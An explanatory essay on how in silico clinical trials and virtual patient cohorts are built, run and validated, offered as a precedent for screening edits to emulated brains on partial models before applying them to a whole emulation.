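# In silico clinical trials and virtual patients as a precedent for screening brain edits

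## What in silico trials are and why brain edits might be screened this way

An in silico clinical trial tests a treatment or medical device on a group of computer models of patients. The name refers to silicon chips and follows *in vitro* (in glass) and *in vivo* (in a living body). VICTRE, one of the best-known examples, compared two ways of X-raying the breast: ordinary digital mammography and digital breast tomosynthesis, which assembles a layered picture from several angles. Software generated 2,986 artificial patients whose breast sizes and densities resembled those of a screening population, and placed lesions in them. It then simulated the compression used in a clinic and calculated the X-ray images, which a second program searched for lesions. Badano (2021), in *In silico imaging clinical trials*, describes VICTRE as the first imaging trial for regulatory evaluation to run entirely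 on computers. Ohmann, Khorchani and colleagues (2025), in *An open source statistical web application for validation and analysis*, report that it took 1.75 years, compared with about four for the comparable trial in people.

In silico clinical trials have no agreed definition. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* (Pathmanathan, Aycock and colleagues, 2024) uses the term broadly for any computational study that evaluates a medical intervention on a cohort of patient models. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) definition, quoted in *In silico clinical trials in drug development* (Chen, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), also requires the simulated patients to vary in anatomy and physiology as the intended patients do. A study of five nearly identical heart models would therefore meet only the broad definition.

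A virtual patient is one set of model parameters, or one anatomy, that represents a possible or actual patient. The modeller starts from a general model of, say, glucose and insulin, in which some parameters are the same for everyone and others differ between patients. Choosing values for those that differ produces one virtual patient. A virtual cohort is a group of virtual patients chosen to vary as a real patient population does. A model is mechanistic if it consists of equations for physical or biological processes, and data-driven if it uses only statistical patterns, though many models mix the two. Chen and colleagues closely examined 76 articles about specific drugs and found that most of the models were fully data-driven.

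Every trial also needs an endpoint, the outcome used to judge the treatment. In human trials this may be a death, a hospital admission or a symptom score. Trials on virtual patients usually rely on a less direct measure. The FD-PASS study simulated a flow diverter, a mesh tube that slows the blood entering a bulge in a brain artery so that the bulge closes off. It counted a case as a success when the average speed of blood in the bulge fell by more than 35%, because such a drop tends to accompany closure. This kind of endpoint is useful only to the extent that it predicts outcomes patients care about.

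VICTRE's endpoint was the difference in detection accuracy between the two imaging techniques. Measuring this accuracy requires two measures that any screening method needs, sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of bad cases that a test catches, which here means the lesions that the reading program flags. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that a test lets through, which here means the healthy regions that the program doesn't flag. Lowering the program's threshold for flagging a region raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, so VICTRE measured accuracy across all thresholds, using the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against specificity. This area equals the probability that the program gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen region with a lesion than to a randomly chosen region without one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect reader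 scores 1.

### Where virtual trials fit among other tests

Researchers normally test a new drug in cells, then in animals, then in people. Human testing has phases: small studies of safety and dose, somewhat larger ones that look for an effect, large comparisons with a placebo or an existing treatment, and monitoring after approval. A virtual trial has no fixed place in this sequence. Balmus, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* that neither phases nor control groups apply neatly to virtual trials. A virtual trial can run before any human has taken the drug, and the same virtual patient can receive both the treatment and the control. Balmus and colleagues also list factors the simulations leave out, such as missed doses, dosing errors, other medicines and the patient's social circumstances.

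Most often the simulation improves a design. Engineers use it to find the worst-case conditions to try on the test bench, and trialists use it to decide which patients to admit. A wrong answer at this stage wastes time and money, but the physical test still follows and can expose the mistake. Trialists can also add simulated patients to a human trial so that fewer people need to enrol. Pathmanathan and colleagues describe one scheme in which the weight given to the virtual results depends on how well they agree with the real ones.

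Replacing a test with a simulation is the most ambitious use, because nothing comes afterwards to catch an error in that step. *Synthetic biomedical data generation in support of In Silico Clinical Trials* cites a type 1 diabetes simulator for automated insulin delivery as a case where people adopted a device early based on simulation alone. The FDA's list of purposes includes safety questions for which a real trial would be unethical. Metal implants heat up in MRI scanners, for example, so researchers estimate the heating in whole-body models, including models of pregnant women, instead of exposing volunteers to it.

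Since 2022, US law has listed computer models among the tests that may precede human trials, but their routine use is still limited. Chen and colleagues searched up to the end of 2023 and found 202 relevant articles and only 48 registered trials.

### Emulated brains and edits to them

The MRI case is the closest parallel to a proposal about a technology that does not yet exist for humans. Whole brain emulation would simulate a particular brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour and, on some views, its mind. The philosopher Anders Sandberg, quoted in Cision's *Can software suffer?* (2014), describes the basic method as scanning the structure of one brain in detail and building a software model from the scan.

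A brain edit is a deliberate change to the structure or parameters of such an emulation. For example, someone might weaken a set of connections in the amygdala, a region involved in fear, to reduce anxiety. A partial brain model simulates only some of a brain's regions or functions. The proposal is to test each edit on partial models and run it on a whole emulation only if it passes. Tests on partial models would correspond to cell and animal tests in medicine, and the first run on a whole emulation would correspond to the first dose in a human.

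Screening brain edits requires an emulation rather than a simulation, a distinction that Sandberg and Bostrom drew in their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation and that *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts. A simulation in this strict sense matches a brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them because it has the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. An edit to the amygdala makes no sense on such a model because no part of it functions as an amygdala. For the same reason, a purely data-driven virtual patient is a poor guide to the effects of brain edits. Chen and colleagues urge extra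 caution when machine-learning models go beyond their training data, and an edited brain lies outside that data by design.

Partial models of animal brains already exist, and they show how much modellers have to make up to stand in for the parts they leave out. The Allen Institute, a research organisation, built a column of mouse visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons. It surrounded them with 179,000 simpler ones to avoid artefacts at the boundary, and replaced the eye and the thalamus (the relay station for the senses) with mathematical filters. The column reproduced several features of real neurons' firing. But a later study cited by Zanichelli and colleagues found that it got another electrical measure, current source density, wrong until the researchers adjusted its connections and added feedback from outside the column. A partial model can therefore reproduce some measurements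 correctly and still get others wrong.

Researchers will probably build such models whether or not anyone wants to screen edits. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that researchers cannot build whole emulations without first producing partial ones. It describes this as a danger because AI developers could exploit the partial emulations.

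### How far brain emulation has come

Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. The table gives their account of the five animals that most of the work has focused on.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map at the level of synapses | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | about 300 | Whole nervous system, several individuals | 136 neurons in a simulated body; zigzag crawling |
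| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | Images of the whole brain; proofreading under way | Mostly single circuits, such as eye-movement control |
| Fruit fly, adult | about 140,000 | Whole female brain; male brain and nerve cord | Whole-brain models that predict responses in feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 1 mm³ of visual cortex, 0.2% of the brain | Pieces of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | About 1 mm³ of temporal cortex | Near-human-scale runs with simplified neurons, to test feasibility |

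Researchers had fully proofread only 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells in the human sample. Mapping wiring is also easier than recording activity, because dead tissue keeps still. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons simultaneously at single-cell resolution. Researchers have reached about half in the worm, and Zanichelli and colleagues see no foreseeable technology that would reach 90% in the mouse. Anyone who emulates a mouse or human brain will therefore have to infer what many neurons do from their shape, connections and chemistry, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

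The Allen Institute's May 2026 article *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that simulating a human brain is "a few decades" away, and a zebrafish or fly brain three to eight years. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons makes a similar guess for humans and thinks a full wiring map of the mouse brain could take about five years and $100 million. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that having people proofread such a map would alone cost $7–21 billion. The Allen Institute's and Schons's estimates are not independent, because Schons led the 2025 report and an Allen Institute scientist co-wrote it. The company Eon Systems is far more optimistic. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, it announced a model of a fly brain with over 125,000 neurons driving a virtual body, and plans to do the same for a mouse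 within two years. It had not released the new part, the link between brain and body, and its date for the mouse is hard to reconcile with the fact that no mouse wiring map exists yet.

A lifelike virtual animal can also be misleading. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) reports that he and three colleagues connected the wiring diagram of a worm to the simulated body of a fly, then trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The model walked very realistically, like a fly, but had no biological meaning. A screen that tested only behaviour could pass an edit on such a model without revealing anything about what the edit would do to a brain.

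### Why anyone would want a filter

The direct way to find out whether an edit reduces anxiety is to install it and run the emulation. If the emulation can suffer, testing a bad edit this way may leave it in panic or pain. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, holds that the moral status of emulated animals is uncertain and proposes a principle of analogy for judging how people treat them. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes his example that if pinching a living mouse's tail is cruel, the same cruel impulse is at work in pinching the simulated tail of an emulated one. That example is about the person doing the pinching, and it would hold even if the emulated mouse felt nothing. The case for screening edits depends mostly on the stronger possibility that the emulation can suffer.

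Copying changes how the risk of harm is distributed. Suppose a drug harms 2% of the people who take it. If 10,000 patients take it, about 200 will be harmed, and their doctors can stop when the first cases appear. Now suppose an edit has a 2% chance of being harmful, and an operator installs it in 10,000 identical copies of one emulation, all in the same situation. The expected number harmed is again 200, but there is a 98% chance that no copy is harmed and a 2% chance that all 10,000 are. Copying also helps, because one test copy can reveal the fault before the others receive the edit. But that copy is still a subject, and restoring it from a backup does not undo what it went through. Searching through a thousand candidate edits would expose a thousand such copies to possible harm. Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one* quotes Sandberg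 on a similar worry: "We don't want to climb to the heavens on a pile of corpses."

Some people think a brain emulation would not be a subject of experience at all. Carboncopies, a foundation that supports emulation research, asks in the title of one of its posts how a simulation can feel if simulated fire can't burn wood. The philosopher John Searle made the argument famous in 1980, saying we have no more reason to expect a computer model of a brain to produce a mind than to expect a model of a rainstorm to leave us wet. Defenders of emulation answer that simulating some processes really does carry them out, as when a simulated calculator adds. An emulation would have experience if experience, like addition, depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, because reproducing those causal relations is what makes it an emulation. It would have none, however well it behaved, if experience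 depends on the physical material, as wetness does. No one can currently test by experiment which comparison is right, and Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness out of their survey.

After the male fly's wiring diagram was released, people on social media made virtual flies play video games and trade cryptocurrency, and at least one onlooker called it torture. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, replies that nobody has uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. He adds that most of the demonstrations he could check did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. This is a good reason not to worry about today's models, but it doesn't settle how to regard a complete human emulation that begs its operators to stop.

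Screening edits on partial models can be worthwhile even if we don't know whether emulations can suffer. If they feel nothing, screening is still useful as quality control and saves some computing time. If there is even a modest chance that they suffer, it may prevent a great deal of harm in exchange for some extra simulation. This holds only if the partial models are less capable of suffering than the whole emulation, and each step that makes them more faithful, and so better at predicting, may weaken that assumption. Sandberg's principle also applies to an emulated mouse used as a test bed. It is unclear how much of the risk screening on lesser models can remove before a whole mind is exposed.

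## How virtual patients and cohorts are built

The number of harmful treatments a screen can catch depends on its virtual patients. To build a cohort, a modeller chooses equations for the disease and the treatment, uses data to set a range for each parameter, and draws many combinations of values from those ranges. The modeller discards combinations that describe impossible patients, such as those with a blood pressure no living person has, then selects or weights the rest until the cohort's statistics match those of a real population. Data only partly determine these choices, so two competent teams can build different cohorts for the same disease. Even a cohort that matches a population almost perfectly before treatment can lead to wrong predictions about the treatment's effects.

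### Choosing the equations

Drug modellers need to understand both pharmacokinetics, which is how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes a drug, and pharmacodynamics, which is the drug's effect at a given concentration. The two have given rise to different kinds of mechanistic model.

A physiologically based pharmacokinetic (PBPK) model tracks where the drug goes. It divides the body into organs and connects them through the bloodstream. In the simplest version, the drug concentration C in a tissue that does not break the drug down follows

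V · dC/dt = Q · (B − C/K)

where V is the tissue's volume, Q is the blood flow through it, B is the concentration in the arriving blood, and K is the ratio of tissue to blood concentration at which the drug stops accumulating. A fat-soluble drug has a large K in fatty tissue, so that tissue can go on absorbing it after the blood level has peaked. The liver and kidneys need a further term for the drug they remove. The software behind *Physiologically Based Pharmacokinetic Model of CYP2D6 Associated Interaction*, which models how the antidepressant bupropion interferes with the breakdown of another, venlafaxine, has 17 organ compartments.

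Most of the numbers in a PBPK model come from outside the drug's own trials. Anatomists have measured organ volumes and blood flows, and laboratories can measure in a dish how fast a liver enzyme breaks down a drug. Gonçalves, Barata and Vale (2026), in *From Population-Based PBPK to Individualized Virtual Twins*, explain how modellers create many virtual patients from one model. For example, they lower the rate at which the enzyme CYP2D6 clears the drug to represent people whose genes give them a slow form of it. Commercial software also offers ready-made populations. According to *Advancing understanding of human variability through toxicokinetic modeling*, the Simcyp program has libraries for pregnancy, childhood, old age and several diseases.

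The assumed variation between virtual patients is sometimes a rough estimate. *Pharmacokinetics of CYP2C19- and CYP3A4-Metabolized Drugs in Cirrhosis* models 1,000 virtual individuals and varies five properties, including the liver's enzyme capacity and the fraction of drug that travels unbound in the blood, by about 20% each around a typical value. The paper cites clinical and preclinical observations for this, but it would be surprising if five such different quantities all varied by the same amount.

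A quantitative systems pharmacology (QSP) model represents what the drug does. Its equations describe how cells and signalling molecules raise or lower one another's levels, and the drug changes one or more of the rates in those equations. *A mechanistic quantitative systems pharmacology framework enriched by multiscale data* presents a model of lupus nephritis, an autoimmune kidney disease, with about 80 molecular species, some 30 of which only track the treatments. The model multiplies the drug level in the blood by a constant to get the level in the tissue, which determines the drug's effect on the immune cells. QSP models usually contain some pharmacokinetics of this kind, and Gonçalves and colleagues class PBPK models as a subgroup of QSP.

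A brain edit has no real counterpart to pharmacokinetics, because an operator can change the chosen connections directly, without having to get a drug past the liver and into the brain. That leaves the question that QSP models address, which is harder to answer from independent measurements. Anatomical tables don't list values such as the strength of an immune feedback loop, so modellers usually have to infer them from the behaviour of the whole system.

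### From parameter ranges to a cohort

The simplest method is to sample widely and discard implausible results. In *Sensitivity analysis for exploring the variability and parameter landscape*, Hilhorst, van de Wouw and colleagues (2025) used it to create virtual patients with several narrowed coronary arteries. They wanted to reproduce the spread of fractional flow reserve in a real trial, FAME. Fractional flow reserve is the blood pressure beyond a narrowing divided by the pressure before it, and a value of 0.8 or less suggests that the narrowing leaves the heart muscle short of blood.

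Hilhorst and colleagues varied 34 parameters for patients with two narrowings and 36 for patients with three, giving each parameter a minimum and a maximum. They took some ranges from the literature, such as 60 to 140 mmHg for mean arterial pressure, and set others as fractions of the model's original values. They then drew 5,000 sets of values for each type of patient, with every value in a range equally likely. About a fifth of the simulations crashed because some combinations made the heart model unstable. They also removed patients whose aortic pressure fell below 50 mmHg or rose above 150 mmHg, and those with implausible cardiac output or implausible blood flow in the left main coronary artery.

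These filters involve judgement too. The normal lower limit for the heart's output is about 4 litres a minute, but Hilhorst and colleagues accepted 3.5 because their simplified arteries needed less flow to produce normal pressures. The filter therefore partly compensates for a flaw in the model. They also acknowledge a general weakness of the method, which is that nobody knows whether the patients it generates exist in real life.

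Sampling and discarding becomes wasteful as models grow. If a random candidate has a 90% chance of passing each check, independently of the others, then 73% of candidates pass all of three checks, but only about 0.3% pass all of 54. *Mathematical modeling of antihypertensive therapy* describes a blood-pressure model with 57 inputs and 54 outputs, whose builders rejected sampling and discarding for this reason.

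In *Efficient Generation and Selection of Virtual Populations in Quantitative Systems Pharmacology Models*, Allen, Rieger and Musante (2016) called a set of parameters a plausible patient if every parameter and every measurable output fell within a biologically reasonable range. They proposed a method that guides candidate parameter sets towards those ranges instead of relying on chance to produce plausible ones. They tested it on a model of cholesterol metabolism, using measurements from NHANES, a US national health survey.

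An ordinary fitting program would start from a guess and adjust the parameters p to minimise the squared distance between each model output Mᵢ(p) and an observed value dᵢ:

f(p) = Σ (Mᵢ(p) − dᵢ)²

This pulls all candidates towards the same average patient. Allen and colleagues replaced each observed value with a range from lᵢ to uᵢ, and minimised

g(p) = Σ max[ (Mᵢ(p) − (lᵢ + uᵢ)/2)² − ((uᵢ − lᵢ)/2)², 0 ]

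The first bracket is the distance between the output and the middle of its range, and the second, which is subtracted, is half the width of the range. If the range is 40 to 60, an output of 55 gives 25 − 100, which is negative, so it counts as zero. An output of 70 gives 400 − 100, a penalty of 300. The search can stop anywhere inside the ranges, so different starting guesses produce different patients. Allen and colleagues repeated the search until they had about 300,000 plausible patients.

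These patients covered the range of real cholesterol levels but not in the right proportions. The next step corrects this by selection. Each plausible patient enters the final cohort with a probability proportional to

(how common such people are in the survey) / (how common they are among the plausible patients)

Suppose people with one cholesterol profile make up 30% of the survey but only 10% of the plausible patients, so their ratio is 3. People with a second profile make up 10% of the survey and 30% of the plausible patients, so their ratio is one third. A plausible patient with the first profile is then nine times as likely to be selected as one with the second, so the two profiles end up in the same proportion as in the survey. The program also scales all the probabilities by a common factor, chosen to give the best fit. In the cholesterol example, it kept about 2% of the plausible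 patients, roughly 6,000, and their cholesterol levels were indistinguishable from the survey's when plotted.

Earlier methods kept all the patients and gave some more weight than others. Allen and colleagues object that a few patients can get very large weights under Klinke's 2008 version. If one of them is an anomalous solution of the equations, it can distort the whole trial. A later method by Schmidt and colleagues weights groups of related parameters instead, but the modeller then has to assume how the parameters in a group vary together. Allen and colleagues give every selected patient equal weight. They can also draw a new cohort from the same candidates, such as one made up only of patients with high cholesterol, or draw the same kind of cohort repeatedly to see how much a prediction depends on which patients were selected.

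All this requires a model that runs fast, as Allen and colleagues acknowledge. In *Improving the Generation and Selection of Virtual Populations*, Rieger, Allen and colleagues (2018) used other search algorithms to reduce the number of plausible patients needed, including a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates good candidates. A more recent comparison, *No one size fits all*, found that no method was consistently best. For complicated models, it helped to train a fast approximation and search that first.

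### Patients from records and hearts from scans

Modellers often have only averages and spreads for a population, so they sample parameter values. If they have measurements from individuals, they can fit the model to each person instead. Balmus and colleagues call a virtual patient synthetic if all its variable parameters are sampled, patient-specific if they all come from one individual, and hybrid if it mixes the two. They reserve "digital twin" for a patient-specific model that keeps updating as new data arrive and guides treatment, and they found no virtual trial that used one.

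Chase, Desaive and colleagues (2018), in *Improving glycemic control in critically ill patients*, make a similar distinction between generic patients and clones. A simulation on generic patients can validly predict only group responses, such as average blood sugar, because the individual simulated patients may be unrealistic. A clone is meant to respond as a particular person would.

Intensive care provides a good example of cloning. Very ill people often have high blood sugar, and how strongly they respond to insulin can change from hour to hour. Chase, Suhaimi and colleagues (2010), in *Validation of a model-based virtual trials method for tight glycemic control*, describe the level of glucose G in the blood with the equation

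dG/dt = −p·G − S·G·Q/(1 + a·Q) + (P + E − N)/V

Here p·G is the glucose that leaves the blood without help from insulin. The next term is the glucose insulin removes, where Q is the amount of active insulin, S is the patient's sensitivity to it, and a makes the effect level off at high doses. P is glucose from feeding, E is glucose the body makes, N is the glucose the nervous system consumes, and V is the volume in which glucose spreads. Two more equations track the insulin.

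Chase and colleagues gave every patient the same values for almost every parameter except S. They estimated S for each hour of a patient's stay from records of blood sugar, insulin and food. This series of hourly values is the virtual patient. To try another treatment, they reran the equations with the same series but different doses.

The median error against the records was below 0.25%. This is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because a parameter that can take a new value every hour can follow almost any series of hourly readings, even if the equation is wrong. The method also assumes that sensitivity would have taken the same course under a different treatment. Chase and colleagues later tested this assumption with data from a randomised trial.

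Some treatments break this assumption. In mechanical ventilation, the parameter comparable to S is lung stiffness. Chase, Preiser and colleagues (2018), in *Next-generation, personalised, model-based critical care medicine*, point out that a manoeuvre to reopen collapsed parts of the lung changes this stiffness. Stiffness values recorded without the manoeuvre are therefore a poor guide to what would happen with it. Modellers are still working out how to represent such changes. A brain edit would pose the same difficulty if the brain adapted to it, because the parameter drift recorded before the edit would not show how the parameters drift after it.

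More personal data doesn't always improve predictions. In the studies that Gonçalves and colleagues reviewed, fitting PBPK models to individuals usually helped, and measurements of kidney function looked especially useful. Adding data on patients' enzyme genes didn't consistently help.

For many devices and some heart treatments, the patient's anatomy matters most. In *Assessing the importance of sex and disease-specific anatomy in electrophysiology*, Solís-Lemus, Barrows and colleagues (2026) built 50 virtual hearts from the CT scans of 25 men and 25 women, about half of whom had heart failure. A neural network marked ten regions in each scan, and an operator separated some of the veins by hand. Software then divided the heart into a mesh of about 2.6 million small blocks and assigned each block of muscle a fibre direction, which affects how electricity spreads and how the muscle deforms.

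Even these hearts are only partly individual. The fibre directions come from general rules and an atlas. The operator sets the wall thickness to 3.5 mm for the right ventricle and 2 mm for the atria instead of measuring it. Solís-Lemus and colleagues also gave all 50 hearts the same stiffness and electrical properties, to isolate the effect of shape. The failing hearts stretched more under pressure, and the electrical signal took longer to cross them. Because only anatomy varied, it must have caused these differences, but the simulations could not show how much the stiffer or scarred muscle of some real patients would add.

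Detail also limits the size of a cohort. According to Balmus and colleagues, a model with simple compartments takes seconds or minutes to run, while a full three-dimensional organ can take hours on a high-performance computer. The inflation tests on the 50 hearts ran on a national supercomputer. Generating 300,000 such hearts and discarding 98% of them would probably take too much computing time.

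### Two patients with the same baseline

A cohort that matches a population before treatment may contain the wrong mechanisms. Take a substance in the blood at level y, which the body produces at a constant rate kin and clears at a rate proportional to the amount present:

dy/dt = kin(1 − I) − kout·y

The drug blocks a fraction I of production, and I = 0 means no drug. The level stops changing when production equals clearance, so before treatment it is kin/kout. Patient A has kin = 10 and kout = 1. Patient B produces and clears the substance twice as fast, with kin = 20 and kout = 2, so both patients start at a level of 10.

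Now a drug blocks half of production in both patients. Their levels fall towards 5 along the curve y = 5 + 5e^(−kout·t), and B's level falls faster. A drug that instead added 1 to kout would leave their levels permanently different.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 10 | 10 |
| Half of production blocked, at t = 0.5 | 8.03 | 6.84 |
| Half of production blocked, final level | 5 | 5 |
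| Clearance raised by 1, final level | 5 | 6.67 |

A modeller cannot distinguish A from B using baseline measurements, however precise, or the final level under the first drug. With only these data, the modeller might fill a cohort with copies of A, match every number in the records, and then badly overestimate how well the second drug works in people like B.

Allen and colleagues give cholesterol as a real example. A patient's LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, can be high because the body produces too much or because it clears too little. Statins act on production and PCSK9 inhibitors, another class of drugs, act on clearance, so the two kinds of patient may respond differently to them. In the team's own cohort, cholesterol levels matched the survey's, but the parameters ranged almost as widely as those of the 300,000 candidates. The team takes this as reassurance that selection preserved the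 variety of patients. It also means that the baseline survey data were compatible with very different internal workings.

A parameter is structurally identifiable if perfect data of a given kind would determine its value, and practically identifiable if the data modellers actually have are good enough to do so. In the example above, kout is structurally unidentifiable from the baseline. One exact reading at t = 0.5 under the first drug would determine it, but a reading that could be off by 2 in either direction would not reliably distinguish A from B. *A virtual cohort framework with applications to adoptive cell therapy* (Anderson, Bazargan and colleagues, 2026) reports a structural problem in a model of bladder cancer in mice. The model includes cancer cells, the immune cells that kill them and other cells that suppress the killers. Ultrasound shows only the tumour's total volume, and the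 paper proves that this alone cannot determine all the parameters. A model could therefore fit the tumour's growth well and still be wrong about the cells that an immunotherapy targets.

The remedy is to observe the system while something disturbs it. Allen and colleagues recommend fitting a cholesterol model to the effects of existing drugs before using it to predict those of a new one. Anderson and colleagues simulated each virtual mouse without treatment, with each of two treatments alone and with both together, and accepted it only if all four results looked realistic. *Leveraging quantitative systems pharmacology modeling for elranatamab regimen optimization* uses a similar method for a drug against multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. It starts with 10,000 random sets of parameters and keeps those that give reasonable tumour growth without treatment. It then selects cohorts of about 120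 virtual patients whose response to the drug matches results from two trials.

A partial brain model that reproduced only resting activity would be open to the same error. Strong excitation balanced by strong inhibition might produce the same firing rates as weak excitation balanced by weak inhibition, but an edit that removed a fixed amount of inhibition could affect the two very differently. To distinguish the two cases, researchers would need recordings of how the brain responds to disturbances, preferably ones that resemble the edit.

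### Errors that a good match can hide

Cohorts can also misrepresent real people when modellers independently sample parameters that are correlated in reality. Suppose that kin ranges from 10 to 20 and kout from 1 to 2, and that in real people fast production always comes with fast clearance, so everyone has a baseline of 10. Independent sampling would produce virtual patients with baselines anywhere from 5 to 20. Discarding those far from 10 would restore the correlation, because the remaining patients would all have a kin about ten times their kout. Hilhorst and colleagues expected their filters to create such correlations, so they used a method that accounts for them to identify which parameters drive the results.

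A filter restores a correlation between traits only if that correlation affects the outputs it checks. If people who clear the substance quickly also tend to respond strongly to the drug, baseline checks won't reveal this because nobody has taken the drug yet. A cohort that treats the two traits as independent will contain too few of the patients a safety trial most needs to include, those whose levels of the substance plunge soon after the first dose.

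Cohorts can also underrepresent whole groups. Solís-Lemus and colleagues report that one earlier cohort of virtual hearts included only one woman, another had 6 women among 20 patients, and a third had 28 among 99. Other researchers have used the cohort with one woman to study heart valves, scarring and irregular rhythms, so its imbalance carries over into those studies. In the balanced cohort, most effects of heart failure were similar in men and women, but the time the signal took to activate the right ventricle differed between them.

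Rules about data quality can unintentionally remove groups of patients. To make virtual copies of their intensive-care patients, Chase and colleagues needed people who had received insulin and had enough recorded measurements and food. They dropped 33 of the 175 patients whose doctors aimed for low blood sugar, but 106 of the 175 whose doctors tolerated higher levels. The second group's doctors did not start insulin until blood sugar reached 10 mmol/L, so many of the patients dropped from that group probably never needed it.

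Even a fair sample can easily miss rare reactions. If one patient in 1,000 reacts badly, a random cohort of 120 has only an 11% chance of including such a person, while a cohort of 6,000 almost certainly will. *Multiscale, mechanistic model of Rheumatoid Arthritis to enable decision making* reports that some types of patient were so scarce among the candidates that the modellers had to generate more like them before they could match the trial data. The 2018 review of critical care models by Chase, Preiser and colleagues recommends slightly over-representing unusual patients when safety is at stake. This makes sense for a screen, although it will distort averages unless the modeller corrects for it. It also helps only with the kinds of unusual patient that someone has thought to look for. *Issues with virtual populations when applied to nonlinear QSP models* warns that a nonlinear model's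 behaviour remains unknown in unexplored parts of the parameter space.

Sampling cannot supply a mechanism that the equations lack. Suppose that the body resists the drug in the earlier example by producing more of the substance as its level falls, so that production is multiplied by 10/y. At the normal level of 10 this factor is 1, so the normal level is the same with or without it. But when a drug blocks half of production, the level settles at about 7.1 instead of 5. The original equation always predicts a fall of exactly half, whatever the values of kin and kout. Even a million virtual patients built from it would all show the same wrong result, and that consistency might make the result look more reliable.

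Valproic acid, an epilepsy drug, can cause fat to build up in the liver. The editorial *Shaping the future of predictive toxicology* describes how Gupta and colleagues combined a PBPK model of the drug with a large model of liver-cell metabolism. To make a credible prediction, they had to include both the metabolic step that the drug blocks and a feedback signal that regulates this step through a protein called PPARα.

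Partial brain models omit mechanisms by design, because they leave out the rest of the brain. For example, researchers had to add outside feedback to the Allen Institute's model of a column of mouse visual cortex. Sampling ten thousand versions of the column's internal wiring would never have supplied that feedback.

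## How a virtual trial is run and read

Like a human trial, a virtual trial follows a protocol that specifies who takes part, what each group receives, how long the trial lasts and which outcome counts. The researchers add the treatment to each virtual patient, run the simulations and convert the output into an endpoint. The result can be extremely precise and still wrong, so some designs combine simulations with human data in ways that limit the damage from a bad model.

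### From protocol to result

*Accelerating Digitalization in Healthcare with the InSilicoTrials Cloud-Based Platform* (Nicolò, Sips and colleagues, 2022) describes a virtual version of AFFIRM, a trial that gave natalizumab to 627 patients with multiple sclerosis and a placebo to 315. In this disease, the immune system damages the insulation around nerve fibres, and many patients have attacks called relapses. Nicolò and colleagues, who work for the company that runs the platform, used an agent-based model for the virtual version. This type of model represents the immune system through the interactions of many separate units, such as cells.

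The researchers didn't have AFFIRM's raw data, so they matched their virtual patients to AFFIRM's only on general features such as age at onset. They simulated five years of disease before the trial began to give each virtual patient a history, then enrolled only those who had relapsed in the past year but not in the past month. Eighty virtual patients received 300 mg of natalizumab every four weeks for 104 weeks, and 40 received nothing.

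A simulated drug acts by changing rates or rules in the model. To simulate a device, researchers often have to fit it to each patient's anatomy. In the FD-PASS study, they placed a virtual flow diverter in each artery according to clinical guidelines and then calculated the new blood flow. Pathmanathan and colleagues describe simpler trials of pacing for heart failure, which left out the device and specified only where in the heart the electrical stimulus began. Researchers can compare pacing sites this way, but they can't detect a faulty wire.

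Researchers can also delete virtual patients whose physiology becomes unrealistic during the trial, which has no equivalent in a human study. Doing this before treatment is part of building the cohort, but it is riskier afterwards because the treatment itself may have pushed a patient's blood pressure or heart rhythm out of range. Researchers screening for harm should count such cases as possible failures until they find the cause.

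At the end of the multiple sclerosis trial, 40% of the untreated virtual patients had not relapsed, compared with 41% of AFFIRM's placebo group. Among treated patients, over 90% had not relapsed in the simulation, compared with 67% in AFFIRM. The model closely matched the placebo result but predicted roughly twice the drug's actual benefit on this measure. Nicolò and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't fully capture complex disease histories, which can make patients resistant to treatment.

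### From physiology to an endpoint

A trial needs another model to turn a simulated quantity, such as stress or blood flow, into an outcome that matters to patients. Pathmanathan and colleagues call this a clinical outcome mapping model and say it is typically statistical. One study, for example, simulated how far the tip of a nerve-stimulating wire would move, then used a statistical model to convert that distance into the share of patients free of complications.

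The simplest conversion is a threshold, such as FD-PASS's 35% rule. Suppose that a 35% drop in blood speed gives the bulge in the artery an even chance of closing, and that every further 10 percentage points doubles the odds. A patient with a 45% drop then has odds of 2 to 1, or a 67% chance. If a flawless blood-flow simulation showed a 45% drop in every virtual patient, the threshold rule would report 100% success, although the bulge would close in only about two thirds of such patients.

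A conversion that gives each patient a probability avoids this mistake, but someone still has to estimate the probabilities from people who received earlier treatments. A new device might slow the blood by the same amount but also irritate the artery wall, and the old relationship would then no longer hold. Checking the relationship requires following patients who have had the new treatment until their outcomes are known, which a virtual trial is supposed to make unnecessary. Pathmanathan and colleagues can cite validations of device and patient models but know of no clinical outcome model that anyone has validated on an independent dataset, so the conversion is often the weakest part of the trial.

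A screen for brain edits would also need a conversion, because a partial brain model produces firing rates and someone would have to decide which patterns of firing amount to panic or pain. Recordings from people who can describe how they feel might suggest a rule, but an edit could change the relationship between firing and feeling that the rule depends on.

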